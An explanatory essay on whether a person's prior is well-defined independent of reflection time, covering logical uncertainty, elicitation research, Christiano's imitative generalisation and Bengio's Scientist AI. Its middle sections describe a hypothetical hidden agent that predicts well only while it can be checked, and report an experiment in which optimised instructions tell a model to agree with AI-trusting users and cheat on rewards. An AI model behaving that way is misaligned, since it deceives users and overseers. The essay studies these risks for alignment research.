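# Whether a person's prior is well-defined apart from the amount of reflection allowed

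## What is a person's prior, and what would make it well-defined?

A prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to hypotheses before taking a particular body of data into account. The term is used in Bayesian statistics and Bayesian epistemology, which treat belief as a matter of degree. A person can be 20% or 90% confident of something, and should revise that figure by a definite rule when they get new data. The rule doesn't specify where the prior comes from. The probability a person states for a claim can change with the time they have to think, the tools they have and the wording of the question, which makes it unclear which of the stated numbers, if any, is their prior.

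Bayes' rule is easiest to use in its odds form. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% amounts to odds of 1 to 4. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the ratio of two likelihoods, each of which is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which express the person's belief after seeing the evidence.

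Suppose a plumber thinks there is a 20% chance that a boiler has a leaking valve. Overnight the pressure falls, which would happen 60% of the time with a leaking valve and 10% of the time without one. The likelihood ratio is 6:1, so the plumber's odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a posterior of 60%. A colleague who accepts both likelihoods but started at 5% goes from 1:19 to 6:19, or 24%, so the difference between their posteriors comes entirely from their priors.

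Bayesians ask that a person's beliefs be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The best-known argument for this is that incoherent beliefs can lead a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person gives probability 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation. That person should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so buying both means paying $105 to receive $100.

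Coherence still allows very different priors. After a hundred ravens, all black, some coherent priors make it more probable that the next raven will be black, and others make it less probable. Similarly, two machine learning systems can fit the same examples equally well and disagree about the next case. A system's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a mechanism proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano should replace the machine's own generalisations with answers closer to those a human would give after learning from all the machine's data. If the human's prior depends on how long the human had to think, the choice of time limit may affect those answers too.

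### How a belief can change when no data arrive

A person who is asked whether 1,003 is prime, and has no calculator, already knows enough arithmetic to work out the answer. Yet even a careful person could honestly give three different answers before reaching the right one.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses two rules of thumb that fit this case. The first is that a number near x has about a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The second is that each prime p has a 1/p chance of dividing a number, where we treat divisibility by different primes as independent. The natural logarithm of 1,003 is about 6.9, so its size alone gives it about a 14% chance of being prime.

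The person now checks for small factors. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two-thirds are not divisible by 3 and four-fifths are not divisible by 5, so 4/15 of numbers pass all three checks. Every prime of this size passes, so the share of primes among the numbers that pass is 0.145 divided by 4/15, or about 54%. The person can check 7, 11 and 13 in a single step, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, so dividing 1,003 by any of them leaves a remainder of 2. Dividing the 54% by 6/7 × 10/11 × 12/13 gives about 75%. The next prime to check is 17.

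| What the person has worked out | Probability that 1,003 is prime | Squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 14% | 0.02 |
| 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it | 54% | 0.29 |
| 7, 11 and 13 do not divide it either | 75% | 0.57 |
| 17 × 59 = 1,003 | 0% | 0 |

More thinking moved the person's belief away from the truth twice before they reached it. They made no mistake in raising their probability. Given what they had worked out by then, 75% was better supported than 14%, although it was further from the truth.

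Christiano and colleagues argue that even an ideal reasoner cannot avoid this. Suppose the reasoner is estimating the sum of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. The sensible first estimate is 0, and a proof that the first number is +1 raises it to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse. They add that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. For example, an adviser could truthfully report that none of the other primes up to 31 divides 1,003 and leave out 17, which does. By the same rules of thumb, the listener would then be about 89% confident that 1,003 is prime.

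A probability also doesn't show how much it might change with more thought. By the same style of reasoning, one can estimate with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime. Then one notices that one number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that such probabilities measure uncertainty from chance but leave out the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. A person who says 75% about 1,003 reports the same number as a person who says 75% about drawing a red ball from an urn with 75 red balls in a hundred, but ten more seconds of thought would overturn only the estimate about 1,003.

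The person found that 7 does not divide 1,003 without observing anything, and the fact follows from what they already knew. One might still call it data, since they did learn something in the ordinary sense, but the calculation gave it evidential weight only by treating 1,003 as a number drawn at random from others of its size. Under the laws of probability, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, so a coherent reasoner would have given "1,003 is prime" a probability of zero from the start. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this idealisation, in which the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they believe.

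The same thing happens in science. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, discusses Einstein's discovery that general relativity accounts for an already well-known feature of Mercury's orbit. Einstein took the discovery as powerful support for the theory, though he had only worked out a connection between the theory and existing observations. Those observations already had probability 1, so updating on them by Bayes' rule could not change the theory's probability.

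### Three things that "a person's prior" can mean

A prior is always relative to some later evidence. What a person believes on Monday is the posterior from everything they have learned so far and the prior for whatever they learn on Tuesday. So the phrase "a person's prior" is ambiguous even if we set aside how long the person has to think, and people use it for at least three different things.

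The most tangible is the reported prior. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state their beliefs as probabilities, and a reported prior is what they state under particular reflection conditions, meaning the thinking time, the tools and the wording of the question. One person could report priors of 14%, 54% and 75% for 1,003 in a single afternoon. Reported priors clearly exist, but each person has a great many of them, one for each set of conditions.

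We have to reconstruct a person's starting prior, which philosophers call an ur-prior. It consists of the probabilities that, combined with everything the person has learned, would yield the beliefs they hold. Some philosophers take it to be the beliefs the person actually began with. Others count any set of probabilities that plays this role over the person's life, and Meacham notes that on this reading someone may have many starting priors or none.

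A person's beliefs can fit more than one prior, or none. Suppose a person's evidence has always excluded hypothesis C, and they consider A twice as probable as B. Starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C fit that person, and so do 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, because the evidence reduces C's probability to zero wherever it started. No prior fits the person thinking about 1,003. Their belief takes four values while their evidence about the world stays fixed, and a single set of probabilities combined with the same evidence can't yield four different results.

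An endorsed prior is the set of probabilities a person would stand behind after reflection judged to be good enough. The endorsed probability that 1,003 is prime is zero, since nobody who has seen the factorisation will defend 75%. An endorsed prior is probably what most people hope to get when they ask for someone's considered opinion. But "good enough" needs a standard, and few questions can be settled as conclusively as a factorisation settles this one. An hour's thought might be good enough for one purpose and a year's for another. If the two lead to different probabilities, the person has two endorsed priors until somebody picks a standard.

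The reflection must also exclude the data that the prior is meant to precede. If the person looks up that data, the result is already a posterior, and anyone who then applies Bayes' rule will count the data twice. The plumber who counts the fall in pressure twice multiplies the odds by 36 instead of 6 and ends at 90% instead of 60%. So the reflection behind an endorsed prior has to be long enough to find that 17 divides 1,003, but it can't include the data. Reflection is easy to separate from data in the case of 1,003, but much harder to separate for a question about economics or medicine, where thinking hard mostly means remembering and reading.

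### What "well-defined" could require

The weakest requirement is that the prior exists, in whichever sense of "prior" is meant. The reported prior easily meets this requirement, but the starting prior may not exist, as in the case of 1,003.

A stronger requirement is uniqueness, meaning that each person has exactly one prior. This is separate from the question of which priors are rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, so two reasonable people may differ permanently even if each has exactly one. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which roughly means spreading confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. If such rules singled out one prior, good reflection might lead everybody to it, which would make the endorsed prior unique. But the rule of even spreading has long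 been controversial, so relying on it to establish uniqueness would be optimistic.

The most demanding requirement is that every reasonable way of asking should return the same prior, or at least get closer to the same one as the person puts in more effort. Measurements of a door's height work this way, since different tape measures give slightly different heights and better ones agree more closely. A prior like this would be well-defined for practical purposes even if nobody ever stated it exactly. But a coastline gets longer when measured with a shorter ruler, which follows more of the inlets, and the measurements may never settle on one figure. If priors behave like this, a statement of someone's prior is incomplete unless it includes the amount of reflection, just as a coastline's length is incomplete without the length of the ruler.

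Christiano and colleagues make this requirement more precise for mathematical questions. They look for a rule that takes a claim and the set of arguments considered so far, and returns a best guess. The guess should not depend on the order of the arguments or on repeating them. For questions that mathematicians understand well, the guess should also settle, meaning that after some argument, no further arguments, even ones chosen to mislead, shift it by much. If a person followed such a rule, their answers would differ only because they had considered different arguments. As of 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no rule that met even their basic conditions. Their examples, from prime numbers to balls spreading across a pool table, were questions that can be stated exactly.

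Convergence is also of limited help, because people may have to rely on an answer before it happens. The probability someone assigns to 1,003 being prime will converge to zero in any sequence of checks that eventually includes 17, but if they have to answer after checking 13, they will still say 75%.

Three different explanations could account for a person's failure to give one precise prior that stays the same across contexts, and the remedy depends on which is true.

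There may be no single prior that represents what a person knows. Their knowledge might rule out 1% and 99% but be insufficient to decide between 30% and 50%. In that case, there is no right number for more thinking to uncover, and a range or set of priors would describe the person more accurately.

Another possibility is that a single prior does represent the person's knowledge, but they neither have it in mind nor use it, even approximately. Their answers are based on something else, such as the first example they think of. In that case the prior is well-defined, but asking the person is a poor way to find it. An observer would have to work it out from what the person knows.

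The remaining possibility is that a single prior represents the person's knowledge, but they can only report approximations to it. These may be off by more than a few decimal places, since the person may have left out considerations that belong in the prior. With unlimited effort, the approximations would converge on that prior. This is the most hopeful explanation for anyone who wants to use a human prior, and it fits the belief about 1,003, even though that belief did not move directly to its final value.

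Bayesians disagree about which explanation to presume. Those who favour a single precise prior see no positive reason to complicate the theory with sets of priors. Their critics ask them to name their prior that, a thousand years from now, a superintelligence originating on Earth will have values close to those of people alive today, and to explain why that number, and no other, represents what they know. Most people could produce a number but would find it hard to explain, and a single answer is not enough to tell which of the three situations a person is in. That requires asking again under different reflection conditions and checking whether the answers converge. Even if they do, the person might only be starting from the same first impression each time.

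## How would a person's prior be applied to data no one could read?

In 2020 Christiano argued that anyone who trains a neural network adopts a prior without choosing it. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labelled examples. Many settings of the weights would fit, and the network's inductive bias determines which one training produces. It may be the setting with the smallest weights, or the one that training reaches most easily. Neither property has much to do with what a thoughtful person would believe after learning from the same examples. As a result, Christiano says, networks need more data than they should and can generalize to new cases in ways that people would reject.

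He regards the unwelcome extensions as a safety problem, and the reason is easiest to see in theory. Theorists call a prior P universal if, for every other prior Q that a computer could calculate, there is a constant c greater than zero such that P(x) > cQ(x) for all possible data x. Given enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same predictions, but with limited data they can differ a great deal. The classic universal prior draws a computer program at random, which makes short programs more probable than long ones. Suppose every character in the programming language has to be written ten times. A program that takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language then takes 10,000. Writing a 2,000-character interpreter for the ordinary language, and then the program in that language, would take only 3,000. The most probable explanation of the data would then contain a second, better prior.

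Christiano fears that the better prior would belong to an agent, because a program that pursues a goal and has time to think can work out a good prior for itself. Such an agent might predict well only while that serves its goal, and do something catastrophic once nobody can check its predictions. He thinks it is unclear how serious this is in practice. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, gave a more concrete version in an interview with Daniel Filan. Training data always contain some mistakes. An honest model of the world will be marked wrong on those items, while an agent that reasons about how it will be scored can reproduce the mistakes, so training favours the agent. Christiano's preferred solution was to start the system with the right prior, so that no hidden agent could outdo it.

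### From a hired forecaster to a background text

Let D be a set of forecasting questions from the past few years, with their outcomes, and D* a set of questions about the coming years. If both are small, one can hire a person to study D and then answer the questions in D*.

If D* grows to a million questions while D stays small, the person studies D and answers a few thousand questions picked at random from D*. A network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest. The person has already applied the lessons of the past to the future, so the network only has to answer more questions from the pool that supplied its training examples, which is where neural networks are most dependable. The machine's inductive bias still has some effect, since two networks with different designs would give slightly different answers. Christiano also accepts that the sample only guarantees good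 answers on average, and that a failure too rare to appear in it would need some other safeguard.

The hard case is a D too large to study. A person who spent one minute on each of a billion examples would need about 1,900 years. Christiano's solution is to put a background text, Z, between the person and the data. In the simplest version Z is a few pages long, and the person takes it as given when answering a question. It might contain models for extrapolating trends, some important assumptions and estimates of many quantities. The best text, Z*, is the one that maximises

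$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

Prior(Z) is the probability the person gives to the background text Z before seeing D. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person would assign to the recorded answer y to question x, taking Z as given. The score adds the logarithms of these probabilities, so it equals the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the text with the highest score also has the highest posterior probability.

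The scheme needs three judgements from people:

- how plausible Z is on its face;
- how probable each recorded answer in D is, if Z is true;
- how probable each possible answer to a question in D* is, if Z* is true.

Nobody has to think about more than one item of D at a time, but people couldn't judge every item under every candidate text, so networks learn to imitate them. In the procedure described in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the developers collect human judgements about candidate texts, train networks on those judgements, and search for a text with a higher score. As the search moves to new texts, they collect fresh judgements and retrain, so the networks are never used on cases far from those people have judged. When the search ends, people answer a sample of D* with Z* in front of them, and a final network learns to imitate those answers. Few people could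 say whether a text has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion, so Barnes proposes asking which of two texts, or which of two answers, is more plausible. The network then learns a numerical score from many such comparisons.

Training rewards the networks only for agreeing with the person, not for being accurate about D, so a fact about D can improve the predictions only if it appears in Z, where someone can read it. Christiano likens the person to the programming language of a universal prior and Z to a program written in it. In the earlier example of the clumsy language, the choice of language determined which explanations were short, and here the person decides which explanations are plausible. The same person may be a different "language" after an hour of thought than after a minute.

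### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. They have D, a set of photographs with the breeds marked, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In D*, which has no labels, some huskies stand on grass.

A network trained on D in the usual way may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits D as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, but it fails when the husky is on grass. People find the rule about the dog far more plausible, and the scheme uses that preference to choose between the two rules. The figures below are invented and assume 20 photographs of huskies and natural logarithms.

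| Background text Z | Prior(Z) | Probability given to each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 1 in 100 | 95% | −4.6 − 1.0 = −5.6 |
| A husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | −11.5 − 1.0 = −12.5 |
| Nothing is known about huskies, so guess | 1 in 10 | 50% | −2.3 − 13.9 = −16.2 |

The third text is the most plausible, but it comes last because it predicts the labels so badly. The first two predict equally well, so the gap between them comes entirely from the person's prior. A thousand more huskies on snow would not change that gap. Once the search selects the first text, a labeller who reads it and sees a husky on grass will probably give the right answer.

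Barnes points out that in practice one would give the labellers a guidebook, or let them study D and make their own notes. The example is also an easy case for the scheme, because anyone who knows what a dog is can dismiss the snow rule in seconds and is unlikely to change their mind after another hour's thought. A person is much less likely to judge a text full of economic models and estimates the same way after a minute as after a month.

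Such a text would also have to express uncertainty, which the table ignores. Christiano wants Z to be able to include estimates such as that the number of people each infected person infects is between 2 and 3, with every value in the range equally probable. The term log Prior(Z) is then a penalty for how far Z departs from the person's prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the person's prior was spread evenly from 1 to 5, a text that narrows the range to 2–3 has a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.4. The narrower range offsets this penalty only if it makes the data about four times as probable.

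With this penalty, Barnes explains, the result matches a correct Bayesian update on the whole of D. Write Z(h) for the probability that the text gives to a hypothesis h, and average the log likelihood over those hypotheses. Then

$$\sum_h Z(h) \log P(D \mid h) - \text{KL}(Z \,\|\, \text{prior}) = \log P(D) - \text{KL}(Z \,\|\, \text{posterior})$$

The term log P(D) is the same for every text, and the last divergence is zero only when Z equals the posterior. The best possible text therefore states what a Bayesian who started from the person's prior would believe after reading all the data. So the scheme could, in principle, apply a person's prior to more data than the person could read. But the equation holds for any prior. If a labeller would report one prior after a minute of reflection and another after a month, each prior has its own correct update, and the equation provides no basis for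 choosing between them.

### Answers better than a person's

Christiano concedes that forecasts made this way would be "human-level" only in a narrow sense. They wouldn't match the forecasts of someone who had practised on D for years, because much of what that person learns never gets written down. They might not match an ordinary network trained on D either, and developers would be reluctant to use a safer system that made worse predictions. Better forecasts require a richer Z, a better prior over texts and better judgement about what each text implies. Christiano calls the need to go beyond human level a central philosophical issue. An engineer can test whether a network imitates a person by comparing their answers. If the network is meant to have a better prior than any person can report, no person's answers can serve as the standard, and someone has to define "better".

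He proposes replacing the person with an amplified human, someone helped by AI systems that split a hard question into parts the person can judge. Barnes explained the idea to Filan with the example of choosing where to go on holiday. The person would ask one copy of themselves about flight prices, another about the climate and a third about the state of their passport, and each copy could pass further questions to more copies. Since people can't be copied, a network learns to imitate the person on small tasks. A second network learns to imitate the person working with the first, and the network from each further round stands in for a larger tree of helpers.

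Debate uses the same tree with less work. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge follows only the branch on which they disagree. Z could then be a whole library. The two systems would argue over what to predict about x if everything in the library were true, quoting the few relevant passages. They could argue in the same way over whether those passages were plausible to begin with.

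Barnes thinks debate also needs something like Z. Suppose one system claims that physics problems usually come out right if one starts from the conservation of energy, and its opponent claims the same for starting from forces. Neither has a proof, only experience with many problems. A judge could settle this by going through all the training data, but couldn't do that every time such a claim comes up. The search for Z* goes through the data once and produces a record that judges can consult in later debates.

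More capable help doesn't remove the need for a good prior, though. Barnes gives the example of a background text that is in effect an instruction to copy the output of a particular large neural network. It would score extremely well on D, but the developers would again have to trust a network's behaviour on D* without being able to check it. Only the plausibility judgement can count against such a text, so the person must find it implausible enough that a text explaining how the network works would score higher overall, even if that text fits the data slightly less well.

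At first Christiano expected Z to be far too long for anyone to write down. Another network would represent it implicitly, for example by supplying the ith word on request, or by unpacking it one level at a time until a person could read the pieces. He later became less optimistic about this kind of compression. In replies to readers he said that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the untrusted network and be roughly as large as its weights. Barnes describes a version in which Z is a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The developers would adjust the weights and the notes together. If a person saw that a snow detector could trigger the husky detector even when no ears, tail or coat had been detected, they would rate the network and its notes as implausible.

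This is more practical than plain text. A blind labeller with only written instructions would have to compute edges and shapes pixel by pixel, but one with working detectors for ears and tails could do the task fairly easily. Still, Barnes doubts that anyone yet knows what notes would let a person understand everything such a network has learned, or judge whether it is plausible.

### How long does the person think?

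This leaves open how long people should think before giving their judgements. To study the machine-learning problems, Christiano suggests treating the human as an "oracle for a reasonable prior" and relaxing that assumption later. This is a sensible way to divide up the research, but an oracle gives one answer to each question, whereas the answer from the person asked whether 1,003 is prime depended on how long they thought.

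Elsewhere he says that the system's prior should be judged by our "real, endorsed (inaccessible) prior", but the scheme collects reported priors, not endorsed ones. Comparing two texts is easier than assigning numbers, but someone may still prefer one text at a glance and the other after working out what it implies.

The conditions can also vary within a single run. A labeller might spend ten seconds on the plausibility of a claim, a minute on an item from D and an hour on an important question from D*. If an hour's thought changes what the labeller takes Z* to imply, the text that did best under quick judgements may not be the best for careful ones. A single time limit would remove this mismatch, but somebody would still have to choose it.

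With amplification, the amount of reflection depends on the tree chosen. Suppose each person spends fifteen minutes and passes three questions to helpers, one question each. With five levels of helpers, the tree contains 364 people and 91 hours of thought. With ten levels, it contains 88,573 people and about 22,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work. An infinite tree avoids the choice only if answers settle as the tree grows, and no one can run it. When Christiano moved to a Z the size of a neural network, he first considered a human with plenty of time to study it. He left people with limited time until later, a step he expected to be straightforward.

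His forecasting example also shows why more time isn't always better. If D covers the past few years, the people judging Z have lived through them. A labeller who thinks hard about whether an economic model is plausible will remember what the economy did and tend to favour models that predicted it. Adding the fit to D then counts those events twice, which is the plumber's mistake with the fall in pressure.

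### Experiments and rival plans since 2025

Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and told Filan that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work in practice. Direct tests still seem to be lacking. In the closest recent experiment, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll improved a language model by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. They used GEPA, a method in which a language model revises the instructions to earn more reward. The finished instructions resemble a Z because they contain what the search has learned and people can read them.

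Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built flaws into the rewards. In one of their three settings, simulated users brought mistaken ideas to the model, and the reward favoured agreement with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. The search produced instructions to check the user's history, then debunk the idea for users sceptical of AI and confirm it for those who trusted AI. In Christiano's terms, these instructions have an excellent fit and a terrible prior, much like the snow rule. Across all three settings, instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating. Models that learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

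The search optimised only for reward and had no counterpart to Prior(Z). A language model judged the instructions only afterwards, when it deleted the passages that described the cheating. Cheating fell and most of the legitimate improvement remained, although in a few cases leftover phrases still encouraged some cheating. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, which is the difficulty Barnes expected with a Z made of text. They narrowed the gap in reward by giving the search examples from a model that had already learned the task. A commenter on their announcement saw "big similarities" to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on it. The experiment supports the idea that a search can store much of what it learns in readable form,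 but it provides no evidence about human priors because nobody in it had to report one.

The plan of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, is closer to the Bayesian side of Christiano's. His Scientist AI would predict what is true without pursuing any goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honest predictions about what agents will do from predictions that an agent makes in order to influence events. A similar worry about predictions of the second kind led Christiano to look for a better prior.

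In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), Bengio proposed weighting each theory of the world by its prior times its likelihood. He expected the prior to be easy to compute and didn't ask people to supply it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he assumed that somebody would provide "a fairly uninformed flat prior". A flat prior doesn't depend on how long a labeller thinks, but someone still has to decide what it should be flat over. A prior that gave equal weight to one rule about the dog and each of fifty rules about the background would favour the background by fifty to one.

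Bengio's proposal leaves people out deliberately. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the predictor as a network of theories that people can query, rather than a replica of a human scientist, which would inherit the scientist's allegiances and biases. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a system that imitates people learns what someone would say, which may differ from what is true. The same objection applies to Christiano's scheme, where the last network imitates what a person would say after reading Z*. Bengio would instead rewrite the training data so that "X is true" appears only for claims that are certain, such as proven theorems, and every other claim becomes "someone wrote X". People would still have to decide which sources are certain.

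Only a small share of the data would qualify as certain, so the predictor would have to generalise from that share to many other kinds of claims. Bengio expects this to work because language models already generalise well to sentences they have never seen. Christiano wanted people to do this generalisation, because a network would do it with its own inductive bias. Bengio admits he can't completely rule out that the predictor's statements will drift from their ordinary meaning, and suggests testing whether they still mean what a normal language model would take them to mean.

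## Is there a prior in the head before anyone asks for it?

Christiano's scheme collects a labeller's judgement of how plausible a background text is and uses it as the labeller's prior. On one view this is roughly right, because people already hold degrees of belief and a good question reveals them. On the rival view, people hold memories, rules of thumb and scraps of theory, and they work out a probability from these when someone asks for one, so the question helps to produce the answer.

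Researchers who study elicitation have leaned toward both answers. In a 2005 review, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan count an elicitation as successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, whether or not that opinion is accurate. This standard presupposes that the person has an opinion to represent. Phillips (1970), in *The ‘true probability’ problem*, describes a probability judgement as a feeling of uncertainty that the person's internal decision processes turn into a number. He adds that memory, past experience and many other things can influence the feeling, the processes, or both.

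A careful researcher could correct for the question's effect on how a person translates a feeling into numbers, and so recover the feeling, unless the feeling itself changes with the question and there is no fixed feeling to recover.

### Four ways of asking for one prior

The statistician Robert Winkler took the second view in *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967), after trying several methods of elicitation on the same kind of quantity. Schick and Lin (1976), in *Decision Making with the Aid of a Subjective Prior Distribution*, list the four techniques in his questionnaire, which thirty-odd people answered. For an unknown proportion, such as the share of voters who support a policy, the techniques work like this:

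- the person names a value that the true share is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way;
- the person says how their estimate would change if a sample of a certain size came out a certain way;
- the person says how large a sample their present knowledge is worth;
- the person says which value is most likely and how much less likely the others are.

A coherent person with a single prior would describe the same curve all four times. Winkler concluded that different techniques can produce different curves, because the form of the question affects how a person looks at the problem. In his view, there is no "true" prior for the statistician to collect. The person has knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, and the technique helps them form a prior from it.

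An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a person's best guess for the share of voters who support a policy is 50%, and they think the true share is equally likely to be inside or outside the range from 40% to 60%. That is about as much confidence as they would get from polling ten voters. An interviewer asks what they would think if a poll of 20 voters found 15 supporters, and they say 55%. Someone whose knowledge was worth ten voters should have said 67%, since 5 + 15 supporters out of 10 + 20 voters is two-thirds. An answer of 55% implies knowledge worth 80 voters. If a real poll then finds 75 supporters among 100 people, a statistician would report a posterior estimate of 73% using the person's first answer, or 64% using the second.

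*Two techniques for assessment of subjective probability distributions* (1971) compared these two techniques directly, using random devices such as irregular dice. It reports substantial differences between the resulting priors, which shrank as the experiment went on. Someone who believes in latent priors can take the shrinking as a sign that practice removes errors in translating a prior into answers. But the participants may also have learned to make their answers match, which people can do without having had a prior at the start.

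A computer program that Schick and Lin wrote helps show what such matching involves. It asks for a prior step by step and flags any two answers that conflict. In their sample run, a manager estimates how many customers will request a service. He first gives the upper limit where the program asks for the lower one. He then sets the limits at 260 and 340, disagrees when the program displays what they imply, and lowers the first to 240. He sets the midpoint at 280 and the quarter points at 270 and 300. These imply that the number is as likely to fall between 270 and 300 as outside that range, and when the program displays this, he disagrees again. After reviewing his answers, he changes 270 to 265, and the program accepts the result.

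The final curve is coherent, and the manager approves it. But raising the upper quarter point from 300 to 305 would also have widened the range by five, and he might well have approved that curve too. He may have believed 265 all along, but nothing in the exchange supports that over the simpler account that he settled on 265 because the program happened to ask him to reconsider the lower point first.

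### Priests and babies

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues for the constructive view on more general grounds. He sees very little reason to believe that the prior probability of a claim is, in general, "a stable or well-defined cognitive entity". People in experiments are cooperative, so they will give a number between 0 and 1 if asked. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, points out that this number may be only remotely related to anything in their minds beforehand, and that a different procedure would produce a different number.

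Several theorems show that anyone who reasons sensibly about uncertainty will obey the laws of probability, so a common reply is that rational people must have priors. Davis accepts the theorems for the sake of argument but says they show only that some set of probabilities fits a rational person, and a great many sets would fit. With one conclusion and six pieces of evidence, there are 64 probabilities, one for the conclusion given each possible combination of the evidence. Any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 are consistent with the axioms.

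He illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. The participants do not know that all Roman Catholic priests are men. An experimenter tells them there are about 400,000 priests, then shows them photographs of priests one at a time, all men. After each photograph, the experimenter asks how likely they think it is that every priest is male. People would presumably become confident of this after a few photographs. One prior that produces this pattern puts a 10% probability on all priests being male, 10% on all being female, and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over the proportions in between. One photograph then raises the probability that all priests are male from 10% to 20%, and eleven raise it to 60%.

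Another prior treats each priest's sex as a separate coin toss. A photograph of a male priest then carries no information about any other priest, and nobody could become confident that all of them are men without seeing nearly all 400,000. This would be an absurd way to think about priests, but the same prior is almost exactly right for judging whether every baby born in Brazil last year was male, and the prior that suited the priests would be badly wrong there.

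The two questions have the same form, and coherence permits either prior for either question. What people know about priesthoods and births determines which prior suits each question. Davis admits that he first considered what people would probably say and then designed priors to fit. He suspects that anyone who models such cases does the same. If so, he argues, the answers may be what is really in people's minds, and the priors may be a theorist's fiction.

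Finding a prior that fits someone's answers is also weak evidence that the person has that prior, because a coherent prior can fit even answers that look senseless. Davis imagines someone who gives "all priests are male" a 10% probability before seeing any photographs, 90% after one, 90% after two and 10% from the third onwards. These answers fit a coherent prior in which the number of photographs the experimenter intends to show is itself a clue.

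This argument is about what follows from theorems, and the experiment supporting it is one that Davis only imagined. A defender of latent priors could answer part of it. The difference between priests and babies rests on knowledge that most adults have had for years and would apply the same way tomorrow. If a person reliably reaches the same prior from the same knowledge, it hardly matters that they had never stored it as a number. Few people have ever thought about whether 38 is more than 5 × 7, but what they know fixes the answer. The constructive view causes trouble only if people construct different priors on different occasions.

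### A fixed belief behind noisy answers

When statisticians can measure a quantity only badly, the standard approach is to assume a true value with a spread of errors around it, then estimate that value from several measurements. Lindley, Tversky and Brown applied this approach to beliefs in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979). In one version of their model, a person has coherent probabilities but reports them with error, so the reports can be incoherent.

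Take the person who gives 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation. If p is the underlying probability of the claim, the two reports are

$$0.75 = p + e_1, \qquad 0.30 = (1 - p) + e_2$$

where the two e's are errors. The first report points to a p of 0.75 and the second to 0.70. If both errors have the same typical size and are independent, the best estimate is the average, 0.725. If errors on negated claims are typically twice as large, the usual rule gives the first report four times the weight of the second, and the estimate becomes 0.74. More questions would narrow it further.

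The method works only if errors tend to cancel. If every question about negations makes people answer too high, asking more of them won't remove the error unless the researcher already knows the size of the bias. The calculation also returns a value of p even if the person never had one. Evidence against a fixed p would be a person whose answers settle on one average under one wording and a different average under another, with no independent reason to think either wording distorts the answers.

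Lindley, Tversky and Brown also developed a version that doesn't require the person to have a true prior. An outside observer treats the person's statements as data, like barometer readings, and uses them to update the observer's own probabilities. But the result is the observer's posterior rather than the person's prior.

A more psychological account of the errors comes from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020). They propose that people judge how probable an event is by bringing instances to mind, or imagining them, and counting how many include the event. Each instance is a mental sample, and the event turns up in the samples as often as the person's underlying probability, P(A), says it should. A person who draws two samples and finds the event in both shouldn't report 100%, because two samples are very little evidence. So the model adds a generic prior of its own,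 with strength β, which pulls the answer towards 50%. After N samples, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,P(A) + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

The table uses β = 1, which treats every frequency as equally likely before sampling starts. Its last column gives the difference between a person's average answer for an event and the sum of their average answers for two parts of that event.

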